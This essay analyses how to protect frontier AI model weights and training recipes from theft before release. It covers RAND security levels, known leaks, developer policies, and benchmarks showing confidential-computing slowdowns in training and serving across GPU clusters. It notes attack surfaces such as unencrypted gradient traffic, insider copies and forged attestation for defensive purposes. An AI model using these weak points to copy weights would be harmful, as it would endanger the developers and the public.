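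RAND's example limits for the first kind of access differ widely. One gives each approved researcher an output quota of 1 GB a month, with at most 50 such accounts. A researcher who used the whole quota for theft would need about 83 years to copy 1 TB. All 50 working together, or one intruder controlling all 50 accounts, would need 20 months, or 10 months for a trillion-weight model rounded to four bits per weight. The other limit keeps total output from all users below 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. For a 1 TB model that is 10 GB a year, while 50 full quotas would come to 600 GB a year. A company would have to apply the stricter limit to get the protection RAND intends.

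Limiting people's access to weights is much harder in training and research than in serving, where operators may never need to look at them. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals, give users full access to the weights and so don't meet the SL3 benchmark.

Companies rarely publish how far they have got with any of this. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She noted that no laboratory had stated this publicly. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to decline. RAND's SL2 requires companies to keep weights only on servers, so a laboratory that allowed this practice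 had not fully reached SL2.

If her estimate was right, most laboratories were weakest against their own staff. RAND didn't design SL2 to stop insiders, and it names them as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL2 gives the whole relevant development team access, and RAND accepts that researchers may make untracked copies of the weights on separate servers. The company then has to search its network for those copies. At SL3, the company keeps weights in a few central locations, and employees can't simply make another copy. The estimate is now more than a year old, and the laboratories may have improved a good deal since.

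### What an early theft is worth

A model's weights become more valuable as training proceeds. Someone who steals a checkpoint 90 per cent of the way through has to pay for only the last tenth of the computation. For GPT-4, whose training cost is publicly estimated at 78 million dollars, that would be about 8 million. The thief would also need suitable data and enough chips, which a well-funded rival may have. From the last weeks of training until release, the weights are worth nearly as much as they ever will be, and competitors have not had time to catch up.

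Thiergart and colleagues expect the period before release to become more important. They describe the main use of SL5 as protecting a company that is close to fully automating its own AI research. At that point, they argue, a model's economic value will come more from the research it does inside the company than from serving customers. The most valuable model might then be used inside the company for a long time before release, or never go on sale, and a policy that tightens security at release would not cover that internal use.

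The argument is about a stage that companies had not reached when the standard appeared, and customers still bring in most of their revenue. But there are signs that companies are moving toward that stage. Thiergart and colleagues point to OpenAI's announcement that it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, in July 2026 OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on roughly eight times as much effective computing power as the Chinese company DeepSeek has in total. If much of that computing power is used to run the model, copies of its weights will sit on a very large number of accelerators, whether or not any customer can use it.

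Running a model inside the company is still inference, so a sealed loader can handle it too. The shift that Thiergart and colleagues predict is therefore a good reason to seal models earlier, as soon as staff start using them, and less of a reason to think that sealing can't protect them. Sealing is harder for weights still in training and for copies whose internals researchers want to study.

### Which thefts and leaks are on record

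By 2024, RAND had identified one clear case, and possibly a second, of a leading model's weights leaking permanently. The models were Meta's and Mistral's, and both developers had already given the weights to outsiders. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a leaked model was his company's and said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Both leaks were failures of distribution, and neither required breaking into a training cluster or a public service.

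Other incidents involved something other than a frontier model's weights:

- Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. This was an insider theft during development.
- RAND cites a 2023 report that AI researchers at Microsoft had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, about as much as three checkpoints of a trillion-weight model. This was a mistake by research staff and not a break-in.
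- In April 2026, members of a private Discord channel got access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos on the day the company announced it to a small group of partners. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays a Bloomberg report, they used the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, along with information from a data leak at the AI start-up Mercor. Bloomberg's source said that they could also reach other, unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it had seen no sign that they got beyond the contractor's environment.
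- American officials have accused Chinese companies of "stealing" by distillation. This needs only a model that outsiders can query. Transformer cautions that nobody knows how much of the ability of Kimi K3, the Chinese model at issue, comes from distillation.

The Mythos group could use the model, as an intruder on the server next to an HSM can use its keys, but no report suggests that they took the weights. Sealing would not have kept them out, because they used valid credentials.

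The public record contains no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights from a training cluster or from the servers behind a public API, but this tells us little about how safe either one is. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. The Meta and Mistral leaks came to light because somebody posted the files. A government or rival that copied weights during training would have good reason to keep quiet, so the record probably overrepresents leaks of distributed models relative to other thefts.

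### What binds developers before release

Anthropic has revised its rules several times, and the changes show how hard it is to tie security to a stage of development. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) set the protection a model needs according to what it can do. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards once it passed certain capability thresholds, whether or not Anthropic had released it. Anthropic promised that if it couldn't put the safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

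Anthropic (2026), a public log of changes to the policy, includes an October 2024 entry describing the security measures planned for ASL-3. Several would limit what people can do with weights before release. Researchers would use tools that don't give them direct access to the weights. Anyone who needed access would have to give a reason, use a hardware authentication device and get an employee's approval, and the access would be temporary. The company would also plant fake weights in its systems that set off an alarm if an intruder touched them. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding. The main rule against standing access to weights is worded in terms of review of "production code", and it isn't clear whether code in a research cluster counts.

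In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 standard covers. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state, but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic put the standard into force eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4. It therefore did not cover the attackers who are most dangerous during training.

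The policy has since changed more thoroughly. Anthropic (2026) called it a "voluntary framework" when announcing version 3.0 in February. That version introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all the company's deployed models. A model still in training isn't deployed in the ordinary sense. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July keeps the roadmaps and Risk Reports as its main parts and covers the ASLs in an appendix.

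OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also ties safeguards to what a model can do. A model that reaches the "High" level must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. The framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the top level, "Critical". OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached either level.

European rules give outsiders somewhat more say. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to protect their models throughout the life cycle, including training. One set of measures covers unreleased model parameters, or weights. Signatories are to keep a register of every device and location that stores them,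 encrypt them in storage and in transport, use confidential computing where appropriate, and limit how many people can reach them without going through a hardened interface.

In the Code, "unreleased" refers to weights the developer has not published for download, so the measures cover a model behind a public API as well as one in training. They don't treat either stage as more dangerous. Companies may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets a company decide that confidential computing isn't yet practical for a training run. The register might be the most useful requirement before release, since a company can't protect or delete a copy it doesn't know about.

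### The training recipe

Besides the weights, a thief may want the methods, settings and design choices that made a training run work, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. They estimate that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months, which would mean that a year's worth of insights cuts it to about a third. A rival who stole them could do in 32 days what would otherwise take 90 days on the same machines. The rival could also apply them to its next model, whereas stolen weights are a single model that goes out of date.

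Sealing does little to protect the recipe, which is very small and spread over source code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Thiergart says that such a secret can be a couple of lines of code. Under a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, copying out a terabyte of weights would take centuries, but about 10,000 lines of code could still get out every hour. An engineer can also remember the idea or mention it at a conference. Participants in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human routes like these as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers, and they worried about accidental leaks by employees as well as about spies.

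The security of the weights and the security of the recipe also depend on each other to some extent. Someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues start with good weight security and add further measures to protect insights. They define five insight security levels to match RAND's five levels for weights. A company may reasonably choose different levels, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

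The main defence is compartmentalisation, in which each person knows only the part of the recipe they need for their work. The two lowest levels involve little beyond good practice. Level 3 adds measures such as formal data classification, a divided network and a programme against insider threats. At the two highest levels, staff might have to work in shielded, isolated facilities and accept restrictions on travel and on whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these rules to reduce productivity more than the equivalent rules for weights. Thiergart considers the extreme separation found in secret government programmes too expensive for companies that must innovate at a competitive pace.

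## How much does encryption slow training compared with serving?

A company that wants to protect weights before release could train inside trusted execution environments, the approach used in sealed serving, but the extra encryption would slow training somewhat. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on one server with and without confidential mode. Well-configured serving lost about 1 to 3 per cent of its speed, while training steps took 11 to 24 per cent longer. Nearly all the delay came from moving data and commands between chips, and training moves much more data than serving does.

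### Where the extra work arises

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that a B300, a GPU from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, multiplied large matrices in confidential mode at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. A chain of 96,000 multiplications took 0.1 per cent longer than usual. The GPU protects data in its own memory by blocking outside access rather than encrypting it, so it has nothing to decrypt while it computes.

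Copies between the processor and the GPU are much slower in confidential mode. Normally the GPU reads the processor's memory directly. In confidential mode that memory belongs to the processor's TEE and the GPU can't read it, so the processor encrypts the data and puts it in a shared staging area called a bounce buffer. The GPU then fetches and decrypts it. Yin and Wang measured 11 to 12 GB per second in confidential mode, compared with 55 to 57 normally. Running many processes at once raised the confidential-mode speed to between 34 and 40 GB per second.

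Confidential mode also slows the commands that the processor sends to tell the GPU what to do next, because each one goes through an encrypted channel. There are hundreds or thousands of these commands per step. Asad and Grunseid timed one command at 3.5 microseconds normally, 15.7 in confidential mode, and about 31 with all eight GPUs of a server joined in one protected group. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a long sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command. In a small program that imitated a model writing text, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long when the processor sent every command separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it replayed a recording.

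GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast interconnect, and Blackwell chips encrypt this traffic in hardware. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that encryption cut the speed of plain copies from one GPU to another by 11 to 18 per cent and raised the time for very short messages from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The all-reduce fell from 185 to 156 GB per second, a loss of 16 per cent. The all-to-all, in which every GPU sends different data to every other GPU, fell from 149 to 130 GB per second, a loss of 13 per cent. Their table lists both losses as 10 per cent, which does not match the speeds they report.

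Some of the delay on these links doesn't come from encrypting the data. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that confidential mode adds 10 to 15 microseconds to each exchange on Blackwell, however short the message. It adds 9 to 13 microseconds on the H200, even though the H200 doesn't encrypt its NVLink traffic. They suspect the cause is bookkeeping in NVIDIA's firmware, which outsiders can't inspect.

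Blackwell's confidential mode also prevents the switch chip that joins the GPUs from adding up gradients as they pass through. NVIDIA left the switch outside the protected area, so it handles only encrypted data, which it can't add. The GPUs have to pass partial sums to one another and do the adding themselves. Hopper's design treats the switch as trusted, which is faster but gives an attacker one more component to tamper with.

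The slow copies through the bounce buffer may be temporary. A new industry standard, TDISP, will let a GPU read protected processor memory directly while the hardware encrypts the connection. Verma and Drean expect it to remove the bounce buffer once processors, drivers and operating systems support it, as do Asad and Grunseid. It would not speed up the links between GPUs.

### Eight B200s with and without confidential mode

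Asad and Grunseid used one server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. Each comparison used the same disks, model files and GPUs. They changed only the GPUs' confidential mode and the type of virtual machine, using Intel TDX for the confidential runs. They restarted the server between runs because an earlier test could leave a GPU in a bad state. One run without a restart showed a 16 per cent loss of speed when the actual loss was 2 per cent. They measured only speed and took NVIDIA's security claims as given.

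Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have a commercial reason to want small numbers. They did publish several large ones.

The main serving test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights. Encryption slowed the eight-GPU server by 2.8 per cent in one session and 3.6 per cent in another, with five runs per mode in each. With the model on only four GPUs, the slowdown was 1.5 per cent.

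These figures depend on patched software. On a single GPU with standard software, a small model lost 34 to 39 per cent of its speed. After each token, the processor has to read back what the GPU chose. Serving software normally copies this result while the GPU computes the next step, but in confidential mode the processor waits for the copy to finish, leaving the GPU idle. Moving the wait to a separate thread, along with some smaller fixes, brought the loss on another model to about 1 per cent.

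Software also explains much of the spread in other serving tests:

- In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a 397-billion-weight model on B300s lost 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, with software that included fixes for confidential mode.
- Yin and Wang saw losses of 13 to 27 per cent on a B300 with vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. Changing one scheduling setting recovered 57 per cent of the loss in one test. Most of their figures come from single runs.
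- Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), from the company where Yin and Wang work, adds a test at a low, fixed rate of requests. The loss there was only 1.1 per cent, because the server had time to spare.
- Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, a very large open model, across eight B300s with vLLM. For a single user, the wait between tokens more than doubled.
- Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found losses of 4 to 8 per cent for a small model on one H100. They work at ETH Zurich, a university, with some support from Intel.

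A careful operator can reduce the slowdown from sealed serving to a few per cent, but one who only switches on confidential mode may lose a quarter or more of the server's output.

Asad and Grunseid found that training steps took 11 to 13 per cent longer in confidential mode, although NVIDIA advertises Blackwell's confidential throughput as "nearly identical" to unencrypted throughput and lists training among the uses. They trained two in-house models on all eight GPUs with Megatron, NVIDIA's software for large training runs. For a 41-billion-weight dense model (one without separate experts), with each matrix split eight ways, a step went from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13 per cent longer. For a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion weights, with the experts spread over the eight GPUs, a step went from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds, or 11 per cent longer.

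They also trained the dense model in FP8, a one-byte number format. With encryption, each training step took 18.0 seconds instead of 14.5, an increase of 24 per cent. Their summary gives the training slowdown as "10 to 13%" and omits this result because they consider BF16 the better choice for confidential training. But developers also train large models with one-byte weights, as Inclusion AI did with Ling-1T, so 24 per cent may be the more relevant figure for some of them.

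### Why training loses more

A GPU that spends most of its time computing hardly notices slower links. The extra time in a step is roughly:

extra time = share of the step spent waiting for exchanges × extra time per exchange

Serving has two phases, which differ a lot in the share of time the GPUs spend exchanging data. When the model reads a prompt, it handles all its tokens at once, so the GPUs exchange a large amount of data after every layer. When it writes the reply, it handles one new token per user at a time. The exchanges are then small and mostly overlap with time the GPUs spend waiting for their own memory.

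Asad and Grunseid varied only the reply length to separate the overhead of reading the prompt from that of generating the reply. With 1,024-token prompts and 32 simultaneous users, confidential mode added 14.4 per cent overhead for 256-token replies and 1.1 per cent for 2,048-token replies. Longer replies spread the overhead of reading the prompt over more generation steps, each of which adds little.

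Training resembles reading a prompt without generating a reply, the phase that encryption slows less. Each step runs whole texts through the model at once, then does the backward pass, which also needs exchanges. So it makes sense that the 13 per cent loss in training is close to the 14 per cent loss in serving with short replies, although the models differ.

The slowdown from encryption also depends on how engineers split the model between GPUs. In two further serving tests, Asad and Grunseid lengthened the prompts from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The slowdown grew from 9 to 14.5 per cent in a model whose attention layers' matrices were split between GPUs, but shrank from 11 to 2 per cent in a different model, where each GPU had its own copy of those layers. Training on long texts probably behaves the same way, which would favour layouts that don't split matrices, such as Ling-1T's.

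Asad and Grunseid blame encrypted exchanges for the entire training slowdown, but they never report what share of a training step the exchanges took, and their own numbers give reason to doubt the explanation. An all-reduce that slows from 185 to 156 GB per second takes 19 per cent longer to move the same data. If GPUs spent a fifth of each step waiting for exchanges, the step would get about 4 per cent longer. For the step to get 13 per cent longer, they would have to spend about 70 per cent of it waiting. Exchanges alone cannot explain the 24 per cent slowdown in FP8, because even a step made up entirely of exchanges would get only 19 per cent longer.

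That calculation uses a test on four GPUs, but the training runs used eight, so the real slowdown of each exchange may have been larger. The fixed delay on every exchange, slower commands, or the loss of the switch's adding shortcut could also have contributed. Each factor's contribution is hard to measure because confidential mode disables NVIDIA's GPU profiling tools.

Even without encryption, the FP8 step took longer than the BF16 step, at 14.5 seconds against 13.95. This conflicts with their explanation of the FP8 result, which is that FP8 shortens the arithmetic, so exchanges make up more of a shorter step.

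Verma and Drean, who work at Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential model serving, found larger losses in a separate set of training runs. They compared one run in each mode, in most cases taking the median speed over 80 to 100 steps. They fine-tuned existing models in two ways. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, as ordinary training does. LoRA updates only a small set of added weights, so it does less arithmetic per step but sends many of the same commands. The table converts their reported throughput losses to extra time, so an 18 per cent loss appears as a 22 per cent longer run.

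| Study | Training run | Eight GPUs of type | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 43B mixture of experts | B200 | 11% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41B dense, BF16 | B200 | 13% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | H200 | 22% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41B dense, FP8 | B200 | 24% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | B300 | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | B300 | 42% |
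| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | H200 | 48% |

The H200 results suggest that encrypted links don't cause all of the slowdown, since those GPUs send data to one another unencrypted and training still slowed by a fifth or more. Verma and Drean describe the slowdown as overhead outside each step's arithmetic, from sending commands, copying data and coordinating exchanges. That overhead is a smaller share of a step with a lot of arithmetic, so LoRA, which does less arithmetic per step, slows the most.

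If a step sends 10,000 commands, for example, and each takes an extra 30 microseconds, the step takes 0.3 seconds longer. That adds about 2 per cent to a 14-second step but 15 per cent to a 2-second step, unless the software records the commands or sends them while the GPU is still busy. Fine-tuning runs often have short steps. A large pretraining run keeps its GPUs much busier, so its loss is more likely to be near the top of the table than the bottom. None of the models in the table has more than 70 billion weights, though, and the largest training runs involve models at least ten times that size.

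Faster chips may increase the slowdown from encryption. Yin and Wang found that the same serving software lost about 10 per cent of its performance on NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000 and about 26 per cent on the much faster B300, because the arithmetic took less time while the fixed delays stayed the same. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes performance on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, as comparable to unencrypted performance but gives no figures.

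### Why an earlier study found far larger slowdowns

A year before these tests, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that confidential computing made training on four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average, and 41.6 times slower for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. If those numbers applied to current hardware, training a large model this way would be impractical.

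The study covered data parallelism, in which every GPU holds the whole model. The GPUs usually sum their gradients with a ring all-reduce. With four GPUs, each one splits its gradients into four chunks. In three rounds, the GPUs pass chunks to their neighbours and add them up, until each GPU has the finished sum of one chunk. In three more rounds, they pass the finished chunks around until every GPU has all four. If the links aren't trusted, each GPU has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt and check what it receives in every round. One all-reduce therefore takes 12 cryptographic operations per GPU, or 4 × (number of GPUs − 1) in general.

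PyTorch, the software used in these tests, starts exchanging gradients before the backward pass finishes. It runs a separate all-reduce each time it has collected a certain amount, so the exchange overlaps with the remaining arithmetic. GPT-2 XL required 142 all-reduces per step, or 1,704 cryptographic operations per GPU. ResNet-50, a much smaller image model, required five all-reduces and 60 operations per GPU, and its steps took 3.3 times as long on four GPUs.

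Lee and colleagues couldn't measure this on real confidential hardware because NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for confidential training across several GPUs. Instead, they wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs' general computing units. They checked this method against a real H100 in confidential mode. Their timings were within about 1 per cent of the real ones on average for language models, and within 16 per cent for image models. But the check used a single GPU, so it didn't test the links between GPUs, which caused nearly all of the slowdown.

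Blackwell's dedicated encryption circuits account for most of the difference from the 2026 results. The test models also increased the slowdown. GPT-2 XL processed one text per GPU at a time, so each step had very little arithmetic and a full set of gradients to exchange. PyTorch's default settings caused much of the rest. When Lee and colleagues let the gradients accumulate into chunks about ten times larger, the number of transfers fell from 145 to 9. Training GPT-2 XL then took 1.62 times as long as normal on two GPUs and 3.03 times as long on four.

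Fully sharded data parallelism sends the weights themselves over the links. In a test on two GPUs, it took only 21 per cent longer with encryption than without, since it needed five exchanges per step.

No shipping product behaves like the system that Lee and colleagues simulated. In the eight-GPU confidential mode it sells for the H100 and H200, NVIDIA treats the links between GPUs as trusted and leaves them unencrypted. This mode is much faster than the simulated system, but someone who tapped those links inside the server could read gradients and, depending on how engineers split the model, weights. Blackwell's encrypted links are the better choice for sealed training, even though they slow it somewhat.

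### A 90-day run and a 12 TB checkpoint

If a training run takes 90 days without encryption, a slowdown of 10 to 13 per cent, the range Asad and Grunseid suggest for planning, would extend it to 99 to 102 days. Their FP8 result would extend it to 112 days, and Verma and Drean's results for full fine-tuning would extend it to 110 to 114. The company could keep the original date by adding GPUs in proportion, if the run scaled perfectly. For a run that costs as much as GPT-4's estimated 78 million dollars, an extra 10 to 13 per cent is roughly 8 to 10 million. These slowdown figures all come from single servers, and traffic between servers adds further overhead.

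A delay of 9 to 12 days matters to a company racing its competitors, but an ordinary hardware problem can cause a similar delay. Losing an unreleased model to a rival would probably harm the company more.

Encrypting checkpoints takes far less time. If 8,192 GPUs each save an equal part of a trillion-weight model's 12 TB checkpoint, each sends about 1.5 GB to its processor. This takes 0.15 seconds at the 10 GB per second that Asad and Grunseid measured for encrypted copies, or 0.4 seconds at the 3.5 GB per second they give elsewhere in the same paper. The processor must then encrypt the data again with a storage key before it leaves protected memory. One processor core can encrypt nearly 14 GB per second, so this adds about 0.1 seconds.

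Ling-1T saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes, and each save took 30 seconds. Over 90 days, that schedule produces 2,700 checkpoints. At 0.15 seconds each, the encrypted copies would take about seven minutes in total.

The delay depends on how evenly the GPUs split the save. In a cluster laid out like Ling-1T's, the software might save from just one of the 12 copies of the model, so each of that copy's 168 GPUs would have to send 71 GB, which takes about 7 seconds. That is still only a quarter of one per cent of the time between saves, and the GPUs could do part of it in the background.

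Reinforcement learning moves weights through the same slow path more often. If an inference server with eight GPUs receives a new copy of a trillion one-byte weights through its processors, each GPU has to take in 125 GB. This takes about 12 seconds at 10 GB per second, against 2 or 3 seconds unencrypted. Sending only the values that changed could cut it to a fraction of a second. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of constant loading by making one H100 swap between several models to answer requests. It handled 45 to 70 per cent more requests with confidential mode off. Better software can make loading much faster. Yin and Wang cut the time to load a 120-billion-weight model into a B300 from 287 seconds to 8.4 by splitting the job across several parallel channels.

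## Can the seal cover thousands of servers at once?

NVIDIA's confidential mode seals each server separately, or each rack on its newest machines, but the largest training runs need hundreds of racks. Gradients must travel between these sealed areas at every step, and confidential mode blocks the fast route they normally take.

A served model can often stay inside one sealed area. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 GB of usable memory on each B200 GPU, so an eight-GPU server has nearly 1.5 TB. That is enough for a trillion one-byte weights and some working space. An operator who needs more capacity starts a second server with a second copy. The two servers don't have to exchange anything, and only the key management system has to verify each one. To train the same model with Adam, the operator needs 12 TB for the master weights and running averages alone, which would fill at least nine of these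 servers.

A bigger sealed area would solve the memory problem, but training would still be far too slow. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs with 288 GB each, about 20 TB in total, so the 12 TB would fit. But NVIDIA estimates that training a mixture-of-experts model with ten trillion weights on 100 trillion tokens in one month would take 16,000 Rubin GPUs or 64,000 Blackwell GPUs. That is about 220 Rubin racks or 890 Blackwell racks, so a single Rubin rack would need more than 18 years.

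### How gradients travel between servers

Each server has network cards that connect it to the others. In the simplest arrangement, a GPU copies its gradients into the processor's memory, the network card sends them from there, and the other server does the same in reverse. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network card read or write memory without the processor handling the data. With GPUDirect RDMA, the card reads gradients directly from one GPU's memory and the card at the other end writes them into another GPU's memory, so they skip the processor's memory on both servers. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA and GPUDirect Storage* describes a similar direct path between GPUs and storage, which increases speed and reduces the processor's work.

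Gradients usually cross the network unencrypted. AMD's *Security considerations*, a guide to the company's Primus software for running large training jobs, covers the two libraries that GPUs use for collective communication, AMD's RCCL and NVIDIA's NCCL. By default, neither library encrypts its traffic or makes the machines prove their identities to one another, and Primus adds no encryption, so the setup relies on a trusted network. AMD tells operators to keep the address where servers first find each other on a private part of the network. It also tells them to plan for an intruder spreading from a compromised neighbouring machine, even on a dedicated InfiniBand network (a fast type common in training clusters).

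In an unsealed cluster this is a reasonable choice, because someone on the training network can probably reach the weights in easier ways. If the owner seals every server but not the network, the network becomes the easiest target. A spy with one old checkpoint could record the summed gradients there and use them to keep his copy up to date. If the machines don't check identities, he might also be able to add his own server to the run.

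### The detour in confidential mode

In confidential mode, a GPU blocks outside devices, including network cards, from reading its protected memory. The rule that keeps out a spying administrator therefore also stops GPUDirect RDMA. NVIDIA (2025) listed the feature as incompatible with confidential computing in its August release notes, and Asad and Grunseid reported in June 2026 that it was still blocked outright.

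The gradients have to go from the sending GPU to its processor, across the network to the receiving processor, and then to that processor's GPU. Keeping them sealed the whole way takes six cryptographic operations. The sending GPU encrypts the data for its processor, which decrypts it and encrypts it again for the network. The receiving processor decrypts it and encrypts it for its own GPU, which decrypts it. The normal route has no encryption.

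Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the detour, but they found that copies between processor and GPU ran at about 10 GB per second for each GPU. NVIDIA says Blackwell's network cards can carry up to 800 gigabits, or 100 GB, per second for each GPU, so by a rough estimate the detour has a tenth of the cards' capacity. Using more processor threads didn't help, because only about one core at a time does the encryption for each GPU. With 16 threads, copies to the GPU slowed from 10.2 to 5.4 GB per second.

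With a layout like Ling-1T's, the detour could add between 14 and 30 per cent to a 14-second training step, on top of the slowdown within each server. Steps in Asad and Grunseid's dense runs took about that long. Each of Ling-1T's GPUs held about 6 billion weights and had to sum its gradients with those of 11 GPUs on other servers. At two bytes per gradient, a ring all-reduce makes each GPU send about 22 GB and receive as much. This takes 0.2 seconds at the network cards' full speed and 2.2 seconds through the detour, or 4.4 seconds if one core has to handle both directions.

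The real figure could be lower, because training software can overlap some of the exchange with arithmetic, and Yin and Wang found that running many processes at once speeds up the copies. It could also be much higher, because Ling-1T kept each group of experts inside one server, and a run that spreads its experts over many servers would send a lot more data through the detour.

Serving runs into the same obstacle if the operator splits it between servers. Some services read prompts on one group of machines and write replies on another, and the first group sends the second a large cache of intermediate results over the network. Asad and Grunseid expect this to be harder in confidential mode, though they didn't test it. An operator can avoid the problem by doing both jobs on the same server, but a large training run can't fit on one server.

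### Admitting and replacing machines

In sealed serving, a key management system checks one server and sends it a key. In a sealed cluster, each machine also has to verify that the others are sealed, because an unsealed machine could copy whatever its peers sent it. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to have an identity built into its hardware, secure storage for keys and the ability to attest. They also want the links between accelerators to be encrypted.

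The number of keys is manageable. Ling-1T's 2,016 GPUs could form about two million pairs, but each GPU exchanged data with at most 13 GPUs on other servers, of which 11 held the same part of the model and one or two were in neighbouring pipeline stages. This comes to about 13,000 pairs. A single key for the whole cluster would be simpler to manage, but an intruder who extracted it from one machine could read everyone's traffic. A central service could attest each server as it joins and give it a credential, which the server would use to agree on separate keys with its peers.

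For a thousand Hopper servers, that service would have to check 12,000 GPUs and switches, before counting processors and network cards, because NVIDIA extended attestation to the four switch chips that join each server's eight GPUs. In NVIDIA's current software, all the GPUs on a host must be in confidential mode, and a virtual machine that uses several must have all of them, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. So the service has to accept or reject a server as a whole. A cluster that its owner has cut off from the internet can't call an outside service for these checks, but NVIDIA supports attestation on fully isolated networks for Vera Rubin. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long it takes to attest or start a confidential machine.

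Keeping thousands of machines on the same approved firmware is awkward because updates can cause problems. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists which versions of GPU firmware and drivers work in which confidential mode. For Hopper's eight-GPU mode, it recommends server firmware 1.7.0 because a bug in 1.6.0 could make a GPU disappear from the system during start-up. Once a machine has version 1.8.0 or later, it can't go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. This keeps an attacker from reinstalling an old, vulnerable version, but it also keeps the owner from returning to an earlier version if the new one causes trouble in the middle of a run. To update the cluster, the owner has to either stop the run or update a few servers at a time and approve both versions in the meantime.

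The owner also needs to enforce the checks by releasing keys only to servers that pass. NVIDIA's driver blocks work until the GPU is marked as ready, which the attestation software normally does after a successful check. But a user can also mark it by hand, so an unchecked server might still run programs. Without keys, it couldn't read checkpoints or communicate with its peers.

Machines in a large cluster fail often, and each replacement has to go through the same process. The new server's chips have their own identities, which the owner must add to the approved list beforehand. Once the server has passed attestation, it needs the storage key for its part of the last checkpoint and new keys to share with every peer. The owner should remove the failed server from the list at the same time, or someone who repairs or steals it could use its genuine identity to rejoin.

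Long runs can also use up encryption keys. Each encrypted copy between processor and GPU needs a new number from a fixed supply, because reusing a number with the same key would weaken the encryption. NVIDIA warned in 2025 that in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, copies fail and the program crashes when the supply runs out. That mode couldn't replace its keys while running, and neither could Blackwell's single-GPU mode at the time. On Hopper, the owner had to restart the confidential machine to get new keys. A serving operator can restart servers one by one while the rest keep running, but restarting one training server usually stops the whole run. A training team would probably wait until a failure had already stopped the run, then replace all the keys.

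Clusters do have one advantage if an attacker forges an attestation, which TEE.fail showed is possible. During inference, a fake server receives the whole model, but in a training run laid out like Ling-1T's it would receive only a fragment and that fragment's gradients.

### Switches that add up gradients

Some switches can sum gradients as part of the all-reduce. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU sends data nearly twice the size of its gradients. With a summing switch, each GPU sends its gradients once and gets the total back. NVIDIA claims that its version, SHARP, can halve all-reduce traffic and cut the time for tensor-parallel work by up to 20 per cent. These are upper limits, and the gain depends on the model and the number of GPUs.

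With ordinary encryption, a switch can add only numbers that it can read. If one GPU sends a 3 and another sends a 5, the switch receives two strings of scrambled bits, and adding them gives a meaningless result. The switch has to decrypt both numbers, add them and encrypt the 8. It therefore needs the keys and has to be inside the sealed area, with its own attestation and protection against tampering. An intruder in the switch could read the finished sums as well as the numbers each GPU sent.

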